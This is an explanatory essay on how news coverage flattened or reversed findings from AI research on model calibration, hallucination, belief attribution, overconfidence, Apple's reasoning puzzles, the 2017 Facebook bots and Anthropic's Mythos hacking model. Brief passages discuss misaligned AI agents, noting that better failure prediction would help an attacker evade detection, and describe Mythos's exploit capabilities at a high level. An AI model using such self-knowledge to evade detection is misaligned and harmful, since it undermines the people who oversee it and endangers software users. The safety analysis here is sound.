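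Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most jobs at first, but by the fifth it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious without getting better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made roughly zero profit. Every model still put its chance of success above 50%, despite failing half the time. The models' decisions were reasonable given those estimates, so the main problem was the estimates.

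In a third experiment, models worked through long software tasks and estimated their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. An earlier Carnegie Mellon University study of trivia and drawings also found that many models were more overconfident after a task than before it.

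None of these models is from 2026, and training may help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model playing text games learned to recognize earlier which games it would lose, but it did not clearly learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same game.

Better self-knowledge would lower reliability risk, because an agent could hand over a task before ruining it. But Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its failures would be more useful to an attacker. They think overconfidence currently limits some of the dangers from misaligned AI.

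### A headline the evidence would support

An accurate short statement is "AI models can often tell when they may be wrong, but not reliably." An editor with less room could write "AI only partly knows its limits." Both leave out the model and the date, so the story's first paragraph would have to include them.

The claim that "models know what they know" is too strong. Some models' stated confidence is 34% when their chance of being right is about 10%, and some models are badly overconfident in African languages. Kadavath and colleagues' title, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know," is more accurate, but even it describes their results on familiar tasks better than their results on new ones.

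"Models cannot know what they know" understates what models can do, because "cannot" means that no model could succeed, whatever its training. One small model's stated confidence came within 3 points of its accuracy on one kind of question, which is enough to refute the claim as it applies to calibration. Gemini 4 Argon's results refute it as it applies to abstention.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes a more careful argument for "cannot", which is that a model's stated confidence is only more text. On this view, training on text teaches a model how people talk about being sure, but not how accurate they are. This explains well why a model might be badly calibrated by default. But Damani and colleagues' reward depends on how often the model itself is right, so a model trained with it learns from more than other people's words. *Language Is an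 Insufficient Substrate* accepts that developers can add calibration from outside, but treats this as a sign that language models lack it naturally. That distinction doesn't matter to a patient deciding whether to check a chatbot's advice, who only needs the stated confidence to be accurate.

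## Three papers on what models know, traced to their headlines

Three papers from 2025 led to headlines that came close to saying language models "cannot know what they know". One explains why models make things up, one tests whether they can separate a user's beliefs from the facts, and one compares their confidence with people's. Comparing each paper with its press release and news coverage shows where the wording changed.

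Some of the changes were reversals, in which a summary stated the opposite of what the researchers reported. Flattening, by contrast, makes a finding too broad but leaves it broadly correct.

### A theorem about making things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes one argument about how models learn and another about how developers grade them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

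The argument about learning concerns base models. Developers create a base model by pretraining, in which a program learns to imitate an enormous collection of text, and then train it further to turn it into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model that imitates its training text well will make certain errors, even if everything in that text is true.

The proof links producing statements to judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. A base model can take this quiz because it gives every statement a probability, which is its chance of producing that statement. If there are *E* possible errors, the model "passes" a statement as valid when its probability is above 1/*E*. With *V* possible valid statements, the result is:

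model's error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The factor of 2 appears because errors are only half the quiz, so each possible error makes up 1/(2*E*) of it. If the model wrongly accepts an error as valid, it must produce that error with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice the error's share of the quiz.

The model can also fail the quiz by rejecting valid statements. Suppose the statements it wrongly rejects make up 30% of the training text. A model that imitates the text well will also produce low-probability statements about 30% of the time. Valid statements can account for at most *V*/*E* of this, because there are few of them and each is improbable, so the rest must be errors. The last term, *δ*, is the gap between the two percentages, which pretraining tends to keep small.

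A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. If the model misjudged 10% of the quiz and *δ* was zero, it would get at least 19% of such questions wrong.

Models can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model has to learn each one separately. Kalai and colleagues showed that a base model's error rate on facts like birthdays should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about most countries' capitals, which appear many times. The result builds on Alan Turing's insight that when a sample contains many things only once, it has probably missed many more.

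Other errors have causes that developers can remove. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten separate tries. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spells the word out and reliably gets such questions right.

The bound implies errors only for models with a small *δ*. Further training can make *δ* large, for instance by teaching a model to say "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a fixed list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". They headed this passage "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models".

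The paper calls a model with a small *δ* "calibrated", which could confuse anyone who knows the word from research on stated confidence. Here it means only that the model closely imitates its training text in one respect. A chatbot could depart from that text, avoid the errors and still be right in 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Teaching models to decline would remove many of these errors, but the usual tests discourage it. They award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses a birthday and no chance if it declines. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth gave a little, though perhaps less than for a fair answer with some false facts.

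*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post announcing the paper, uses two of the company's models to illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score for accuracy alone | 22 | 24 |
| Score with one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

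On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Taking off one point per error puts it 47 points behind, and even a twentieth of a point per error would put GPT-5-thinking-mini in front. But under the one-point penalty, a model that answered nothing would score 0 and beat them both, so the penalty has to depend on how much harm a wrong answer does.

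In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers ran SimpleQA again. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the researchers added an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer and got 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%, which showed that its lower accuracy had come from declining questions rather than from knowing less.

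They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 43 to 52 when each wrong answer lost a point. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy for all four.

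Hallucination was still a serious problem for these models. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the question included a warning of a three-point penalty per error, so they would have done better by never answering.

### "Mathematically inevitable"

OpenAI ended its post with a list of misconceptions, including "Hallucinations are inevitable." The company replied that they are not, because models can abstain when uncertain. Less than two weeks later, Computerworld published an article headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws".

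An article in The Conversation, which Live Science republished, made a similar claim. It said the paper showed that hallucinations are "mathematically inevitable" and not just a side effect of how developers currently train AI, whereas Kalai and colleagues had blamed training and grading. The article also attributed the factor of 2 in the bound to mistakes that build up as a model writes word by word. But the proof treats each statement as a whole, and Kalai and colleagues stress that it does not rely on next-word prediction. Readers could easily conclude from the article that no system that writes word by word will ever be reliable.

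Much of the article is accurate, however. Its author kept the word "base" in the example about birthdays, described the nine tests correctly, explained the proposed change to grading, and even wrote that reducing hallucinations "wouldn't be difficult" with the paper's insights. The article's main objections were commercial: users might abandon a chatbot that declined 30% of their questions, and measuring uncertainty takes extra computing power. Both points may be right, but they are reasons companies might choose not to fix the problem, not support for the headline claim that mathematics prevents them from fixing it.

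McKissock (2025) then repeated the claim in *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI*, a post for the library at the Illinois Institute of Technology: "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable" (an LLM is a large language model). McKissock lists the paper as a source, but the footnote for the paper's supposed finding of inevitability leads to Computerworld. The post does not mention base models, a model's option of declining to answer, or OpenAI's denial. Its advice to check facts and consult a librarian is good whether or not the claim is true.

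In TechCrunch's *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, Ha (2025) quoted OpenAI's statement that hallucinations "remain a fundamental challenge" and added that they will never be completely eliminated. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* opened with that claim too, but said in the same sentence that models may get better at recognizing their own uncertainty.

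Some accounts got the main point right, though the material was technical and their writers had no special access. Digital Watch's *OpenAI study links AI hallucinations to flawed testing incentives* put the argument about grading in its headline. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* reported that hallucinations are not inevitable, and United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* recommended "systematic evaluation reform".

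### The best case for the headline

The research supports Computerworld's headline more than OpenAI's list of misconceptions might suggest. The bound is a theorem that covers base models of any design. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call errors on rarely repeated facts "unavoidable". Kalai and Santosh Vempala, another of the four researchers, had titled an earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

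Developers train base models further to make chatbots, but this has not removed the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Vempala (2025) argued that the further training makes the problem worse by penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Other theorists have shown that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A journalist could reasonably have concluded that hallucination has mathematical causes and would be hard to eliminate from a useful chatbot.

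OpenAI also writes in its post that accuracy "will never reach 100%", which is easy to misread. No model can get every question right, because some have no answer that anyone can find, but a model can decline to answer those instead of stating a falsehood.

The earlier theorem is narrower than its title. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theorem's framework defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that wasn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

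"OpenAI admits" is wrong even on the most generous reading. Computerworld made the theorem seem broader than it is by omitting its restriction to base models, and reversed the company's stated conclusion by presenting the claim as an admission. A headline such as "AI will keep making things up until tests reward 'I don't know'" would have been about as short and much closer to the paper's argument.

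The difference affects what people can reasonably ask of AI companies. If hallucinations were inevitable, users could do little except check every answer. But if grading partly causes them, customers and regulators can also ask developers to use tests that penalize false answers.

### Models that corrected their users

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about what people believe, what they know and what is true. They published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*.

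Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models in an early version of the study. In one type of question, they stated a belief in the first person and then asked about it: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is any statement, such as "humans use only 10% of their brains". The right answer is yes, because the question is about what the speaker believes. Models often answered no, on the grounds that the statement was false.

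The journal's press release, available as Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives average results for older and newer models. "Newer" means released from May 2024 onwards, so some of these models were 18 months old when the paper came out.

| | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
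| Accuracy in judging false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Reduction when the user's belief was false instead of true | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Reduction when another person's belief was false instead of true | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The averages hide large differences between models. When the user's belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, while DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

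The newer models could usually accept that someone else, such as Mary, believed something false, so they had some ability to separate a belief from a fact. They failed mainly when the user held the false belief, often because they corrected the user instead of answering the question. Developers train chatbots not to endorse misinformation, which might explain these corrections.

The question is also odd, since few people state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. Someone who is wrong about the brain may be better off with the correction. But the skill can matter in practice. In PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, Zou gives the example of a tutor, who has to understand what a confused mathematics student wrongly believes in order to help.

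### From "acknowledge" to "correct"

The press release is faithful to the paper. It states that models tended to correct the user "instead of acknowledging the belief". It also warns that models without this ability could help to spread misinformation. That warning would make more sense if the models had left false beliefs uncorrected, and a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that they had.

Scimex, a website that supplies research news to journalists, carries a page titled *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, which reproduces the release in full beneath a short summary. The summary says all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", but the release says the models' mistake was correcting the user.

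The summary also changes the release's example to match its error. In the release, mental health doctors often need to acknowledge a patient's false belief, whereas in the summary they need to pick up and challenge it. Because the example changed too, whoever wrote the summary had probably understood the whole finding backwards, rather than just chosen one verb carelessly.

The Independent's *ChatGPT can't tell the difference between beliefs and facts* made a different mistake. The headline dropped the word "reliably" from the paper's title, which made an uneven ability seem absent. The article then reported that all the models "failed at recognising false beliefs and statements", which is hard to reconcile with the newer models judging 91.5% of false statements correctly. The account is severe underclaiming rather than a clear reversal, because the Independent did not claim that the models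 had failed to correct anyone.

Stanford University, where most of the researchers worked, wrote in *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* that AI systems often fail "to recognize when a human holds a false belief". To recognize a belief can mean accepting that someone holds it or noticing that it is false, and only the first meaning fits the study. Zou makes this clear in the interview that follows. He describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. He explains that the model will refuse to acknowledge the belief and will call it a myth.

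The wording in these accounts ranges from accurate to the opposite of the finding.

| Source | What the models failed to do | Does it match the finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the paper | "acknowledge first-person false beliefs" | Yes |
| Nature Asia | "reliably acknowledge a user's incorrect beliefs" | Yes |
| Stanford University | "recognize when a human holds a false belief" | Only in one sense of "recognize" |
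| The Independent | "consistently identify when a belief is false" | No, this is a different ability |
| Scimex | "correct the false belief" | No, this is the opposite |

Websites that condense other outlets' stories used similar wording. An extract in Briefly's *LLMs struggle to distinguish between facts and beliefs* described models as "especially poor at recognizing when a belief is false". Particle.news' *Stanford Study Finds Leading AI Models Fail to Distinguish Belief From Fact* reported that models were about a third less likely to "flag" a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. The word "flag" makes little sense here, because nobody needs to flag a true belief, but "acknowledge" would fit.

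The accurate and reversed versions both describe a reliability risk, but their remedies are opposite. A reader of Scimex's summary would expect a chatbot to go along with a patient's delusion and might want developers to make it contradict people more. In the study, the models contradicted people when the correct answer was to acknowledge a belief. Chatbots may also encourage delusions in long conversations, but a test with single questions cannot show whether they do.

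### Overconfident chatbots and overconfident people

Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the last of the three papers in *Memory & Cognition* in 2025. They asked people and four language models to answer trivia questions, predict the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identify drawings in a game like Pictionary. Their university publicized the findings in a press release, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, whose full headline ends in "Even When They're Wrong".

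Before the tasks, both the people and the models tended to overestimate how well they would do. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimates, but the models generally did not. Cash gave the example of a person who expects to get 18 questions right, gets 15 and then guesses 16. On average, Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one and then estimated more than 14.

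Gemini's result, the most memorable number in the release, was not typical of the four models. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of the 20 drawings on average, about as many as the people did. Anthropic's Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other models.

Early results for the football games fit the headline even less well. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, a poster about three of their experiments, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) reported that ChatGPT's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, was slightly overconfident, and the human participants were slightly underconfident. The participants and both chatbots were poor at telling which of their predictions were more likely to be right. A headline based on this experiment alone might have been "ChatGPT judges its football predictions better than people do".

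The word "remain" in the headline refers to data collected over two years, in which the researchers used successive versions of the models. Bittel presents this as a strength, because overconfidence kept appearing as the models changed. That is a fair point about the models of those two years, but the study could not cover later ones. Newer models have given mixed results, and some of the best were underconfident on certain tests.

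The release is more careful than its headline. Bittel mentions human overconfidence in the second paragraph and includes Cash's warning that rapid change makes general conclusions about AI difficult. Oppenheimer adds that models might do better with thousands or millions of trials. Readers who see only the headline miss most of this. The same is true of Simmons's *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, a version of the release on a neuroscience news site, whose new headline also leaves out human overconfidence.

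The headline is an example of flattening because it keeps the study's main result about chatbots but omits the task, the age of the models and the comparison with people. Without that comparison, readers may think only machines are overconfident. People were overconfident too, but unlike the models, they adjusted afterwards. "People and chatbots both overrate themselves, but only people learn from it" would have kept this more interesting half of the finding.

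### Three different starting points

The wording went wrong at a different step in each case.

| Paper | Main finding | Official account | Later account | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Base models must make some errors, but a model that declines can avoid them | OpenAI called inevitability a misconception | Computerworld reported that OpenAI had admitted it | Flattening of the theorem and reversal of the conclusion, in the news |
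| Suzgun and colleagues | Models often corrected a user's false belief when asked to acknowledge it | Nature Asia reported this accurately | Scimex reported that models failed to correct it | Reversal, in a summary for journalists |
| Cash and colleagues | People and models were both often overconfident, but only people adjusted | Bittel gave the full result under a headline about chatbots | Simmons had a similar headline | Flattening, in the university's headline |

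In the Cardiff studies of health news, most exaggerated stories followed press releases that were already exaggerated. Here, both reversals appeared after an official account had stated the finding correctly, so an accurate release does not guarantee an accurate story. Scimex published its reversed summary on the same page as the correct version.

Three cases cannot show how often this happens. These papers attracted attention partly because their headlines looked wrong, whereas the Cardiff team collected every relevant press release that 20 universities issued in one year. Even the hallucination paper received mixed coverage, with some outlets repeating the reversal and others correctly explaining the argument about grading. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to choose AI papers at random and collect all the coverage of each one. They would also need to trace who copied whom, because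 an error that a library guide takes from Computerworld is not a second, independent error.

The Cardiff scale would miss the clearest reversal, because "failed to correct" is no stronger a claim than "failed to acknowledge". To catch it, coders would have to check whether both statements could be true.

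## Reports that AI cannot reason and reports that it is dangerous

The stories about hallucination, belief and overconfidence mostly made AI look weaker, or harder to improve, than the research did. In June 2025 a paper from Apple led to reports that AI cannot reason. Other stories have made AI look more threatening. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led to reports that AI had become dangerously good at hacking. Critics called both sets of reports exaggerated, and they were partly right in both cases.

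### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles because the usual mathematics exams may have been in the models' training data. For example, models had done worse on a 2025 American exam than on the 2024 one, although people had done better on the 2025 exam. With puzzles, the team could raise the difficulty one step at a time and have software check every move.

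The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of discs of different sizes on the first of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

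The team compared the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with closely matched models that answer directly. The results fell into three ranges of difficulty:

- On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better, and wrote less.
- On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better.
- On hard puzzles, both kinds of model scored close to zero.

Shojaee and colleagues called the last result an "accuracy collapse". On the Tower of Hanoi, it began at seven or eight discs. Near that point, the reasoning models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Even when given the solution method, they failed at about the same number of discs.

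Across puzzles, the number of moves required did not predict failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The researchers suspected this was because River Crossing solutions were rarer on the web. They concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but added that their puzzles covered only a narrow part of reasoning.

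### Output limits and an impossible puzzle

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised two objections that other critics were also making. Lawsen later said he had written the reply as a joke, with Anthropic's Claude Opus doing most of the writing, but the objections deserve an answer.

One explanation was that the models reached the limit on answer length. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the Apple team allowed up to 64,000 per answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 discs about 82,000, so no model could have written out the 13-disc solution, however well it understood the puzzle. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, models usually wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

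In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus defended the Apple paper by pointing out that output limits cannot explain a collapse at eight discs, where the full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen had first calculated a limit of six or seven discs because he mistakenly assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves at every step. In a corrected version, he accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were ending their answers early. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs.

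Small errors could also add up over a long answer. Lawsen calculated that a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right would produce 10,000 tokens without an error less than 37% of the time. A constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results well, though. A model that made one mistake every 40 moves would finish a 31-move puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished it. The models seem to have made more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew.

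Critics were also right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models as failing those puzzles. The revised paper leaves them out, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 discs. The team says its main finding still holds because most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not tested. They asked for only a few moves at a time so that output limits could not cause failures, but the model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved discs back and forth without making progress. But on River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved a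 puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. These results support Apple's critics on the large River Crossing puzzles and its defenders on the Tower of Hanoi.

Marcus and Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, disagreed about what a failure on the Tower of Hanoi means. Marcus argued that a system unable to carry out a simple procedure cannot be trusted with military strategy or molecular biology. He compared a model that writes a program to solve the puzzle to a student who uses software in a calculus exam meant to test understanding. In an essay quoted by The Decoder, Chan replied that people also rely on shortcuts, and asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools its users have. Marcus's argument is stronger when the concern is unreliable models, since users may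 not know when a model needs a tool, but Chan's is stronger when the concern is dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can give a model whatever tools it needs.

### What the coverage added

Tangermann's Futurism article, *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper That Pours Cold Water*, was one of the more sweeping accounts. Ruben Hassid, creator of an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, made a broader claim in a post that VentureBeat quoted. The *Guardian* published a version of an essay by Marcus under a headline about puzzles children can solve.

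| Coverage | Claim | What the Apple team did or found |
|---|---|---|
| Futurism | The paper "pours cold water on the entire AI industry" | Tested reasoning models from three companies on four puzzles |
| Futurism | The industry overstates the abilities of models including o3 and Gemini | Tested o3-mini, a smaller model than o3, and nothing from Google |
| Futurism | Models fail on complex problems because of "overthinking" | Found overthinking on easy puzzles, and less working on the hardest ones |
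| Hassid | Apple "proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all" | Found that reasoning models did better on medium puzzles |
| The *Guardian* | AI breaks down over "puzzles a child can do" | Found that models could solve the smallest versions, and did not test people |

Tangermann did quote the researchers' cautious conclusion, with its "may be", near the end of the article. Neither the headline nor the paper's title, "The Illusion of Thinking", expressed that doubt. A journalist who wrote that Apple had found AI's thinking to be an illusion would have been repeating the researchers' own words. The programmer Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved because the title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

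### What models have done in mathematics since

The general claim that AI cannot reason is now clearly false. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, a month after the Apple paper, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The same month, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.

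A proof of that kind depends on a long chain of steps, and one false step can ruin it. It is hard to see what "reasoning" could mean if producing such a proof does not count. But the Apple team had measured how well certain models from early 2025 could write out a list of moves, alone and without tools. A proof by a team of much newer agents does not change that result or show that each agent could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. Someone would have to give the new models the puzzles to find out.

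A reader who took the 2025 headlines as lasting facts about AI would have been badly unprepared for 2026. Bowman feared this kind of harm from underclaiming, although the headlines may not have changed many readers' expectations.

### The chatbots that "invented a language"

Alarming stories about AI are much older than Mythos. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained two chatbots to bargain with each other over a set of objects, and the bots drifted from normal English. According to Fortune (2026), one would say something like "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest to the other bot. Rash (2017) noted in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that Facebook had explained on its blog that the bots might do this.

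The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they changed the settings to keep the bots to English. Between July 30 and August 1, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut its AI down. The *Telegraph* wrote that Facebook "shuts down robots after they invent their own language". According to the fact-checking site BOOM, *International Business Times* asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) quoted the *Sun* asking "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News describing an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said the shutdown happened because "things got out of hand".

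Even the corrections differ on whether Facebook shut anything down. Fortune says the research continued, while The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* says Facebook ended the project because the bots did not do what the researchers wanted. Both say fear had nothing to do with it. The bots really had stopped using ordinary English and the researchers had intervened, so the false stories needed little invention. Journalists added a frightening motive, which turned a routine adjustment into a story about capability risk.

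### A model Anthropic would not release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it was too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to selected organizations to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar models. According to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Most of these flaws were still secret, so readers could not check them as they could check the numbers in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' case against a paper.

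Reporters therefore had to rely heavily on the company's account at first, and their versions of it differed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) put the number of flaws in the tens of thousands. Axios also reported that the model still needed skilled people to direct it and check its results, which a summary such as "AI can hack anything" would leave out.

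Officials in several countries soon met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules for how companies release new models after safety testing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, urged policymakers to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, was calmer. The institute ran its own tests of the model and found "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

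By May 20 some of the coverage had become less alarmed. Insurance Journal's article said that the early fears "are looking overstated" and that some security experts thought the wider response was overblown. Its headline left out "looking", which made the claim sound more certain. A quiet month was weak evidence that the fears were overstated, because Anthropic had kept the model from the public, including most would-be attackers.

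### What Epoch AI's review found

The research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026), which treats finding a software flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), reaching in April 2026 a level expected around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, but they relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests that were too easy for both models.

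The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Since curl is among the most closely inspected software in the world, there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

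"Mythos is a leap in hacking" and "Mythos is hype" are both oversimplified. The evidence for a leap is strong for exploiting flaws but uncertain for finding them. Calling Mythos hype is therefore wrong about exploitation, which was the more alarming half of Anthropic's claim.

### Who gained from the simple versions

Some people suspected Apple of belittling its rivals because it had fallen behind them, and the paper came out just before the company's annual developers' conference. That is a guess about motive, and Apple was promoting its own AI features at the time. Commentators benefited more visibly. More than 150,000 people read Marcus's essay *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, a record for his newsletter. He had made similar arguments for almost thirty years, so he did not invent the position to win readers, and he admitted in the essay that the paper's argument had a weakness. Hassid attracted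 attention by posting that AI doesn't reason, even though he sells an AI product.

The outlets, unlike Facebook, had something to gain from the 2017 story. It appeared days after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued in public about whether AI was dangerous, and The Logical Indian accused publishers of exploiting the argument for clicks.

The company stood to benefit from describing Mythos as both powerful and too risky to release. SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, pointed out that such a description guarantees attention from security teams and investors. But withholding a product also means losing sales, and a claim can be good publicity and still be true. Sceptics also had a simple version, that the claims were overstated, which makes a better headline than saying that Mythos was ahead of trend at one of two tasks.

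### How far the corrections travelled

Lawsen's joke reply to Apple shows how a correction can go wrong. Many people shared it as a serious rebuttal, and VentureBeat reported that his change of format "eliminated the collapse entirely", although he had run only a few preliminary trials. In an essay excerpted in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025), Lawsen wrote that he had meant the reply as "obvious satire", but that a researcher then told him real conference submissions were often about as good.

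His explanation did not reach everyone who had seen the joke. RCR Wireless, which had credited the reply to Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back*, later added a note explaining the mistake but kept the headline, marking the company's name with an asterisk. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still circulating the reply as genuine. Five months later, Shin (2025) attributed the reply to Anthropic researchers in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a blog post about a journal club's discussion of Apple's paper. He corrected the post six days later, when a colleague at Anthropic told him of the mistake. The joke did not discredit every objection to Apple's paper. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued in earnest that flaws in the tests had distorted the results.

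Corrections to the Facebook story came quickly. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected on July 31, and The Register debunked the story the next day. Some outlets printed the alarming and accurate versions together. Dazed, for example, ran a headline saying Facebook had killed its bots above an article explaining that nobody had feared a rebellion. Yet in February 2026, Fortune was still explaining what had really happened. This suggests that the original story persisted, but it doesn't show how many people still believed it.

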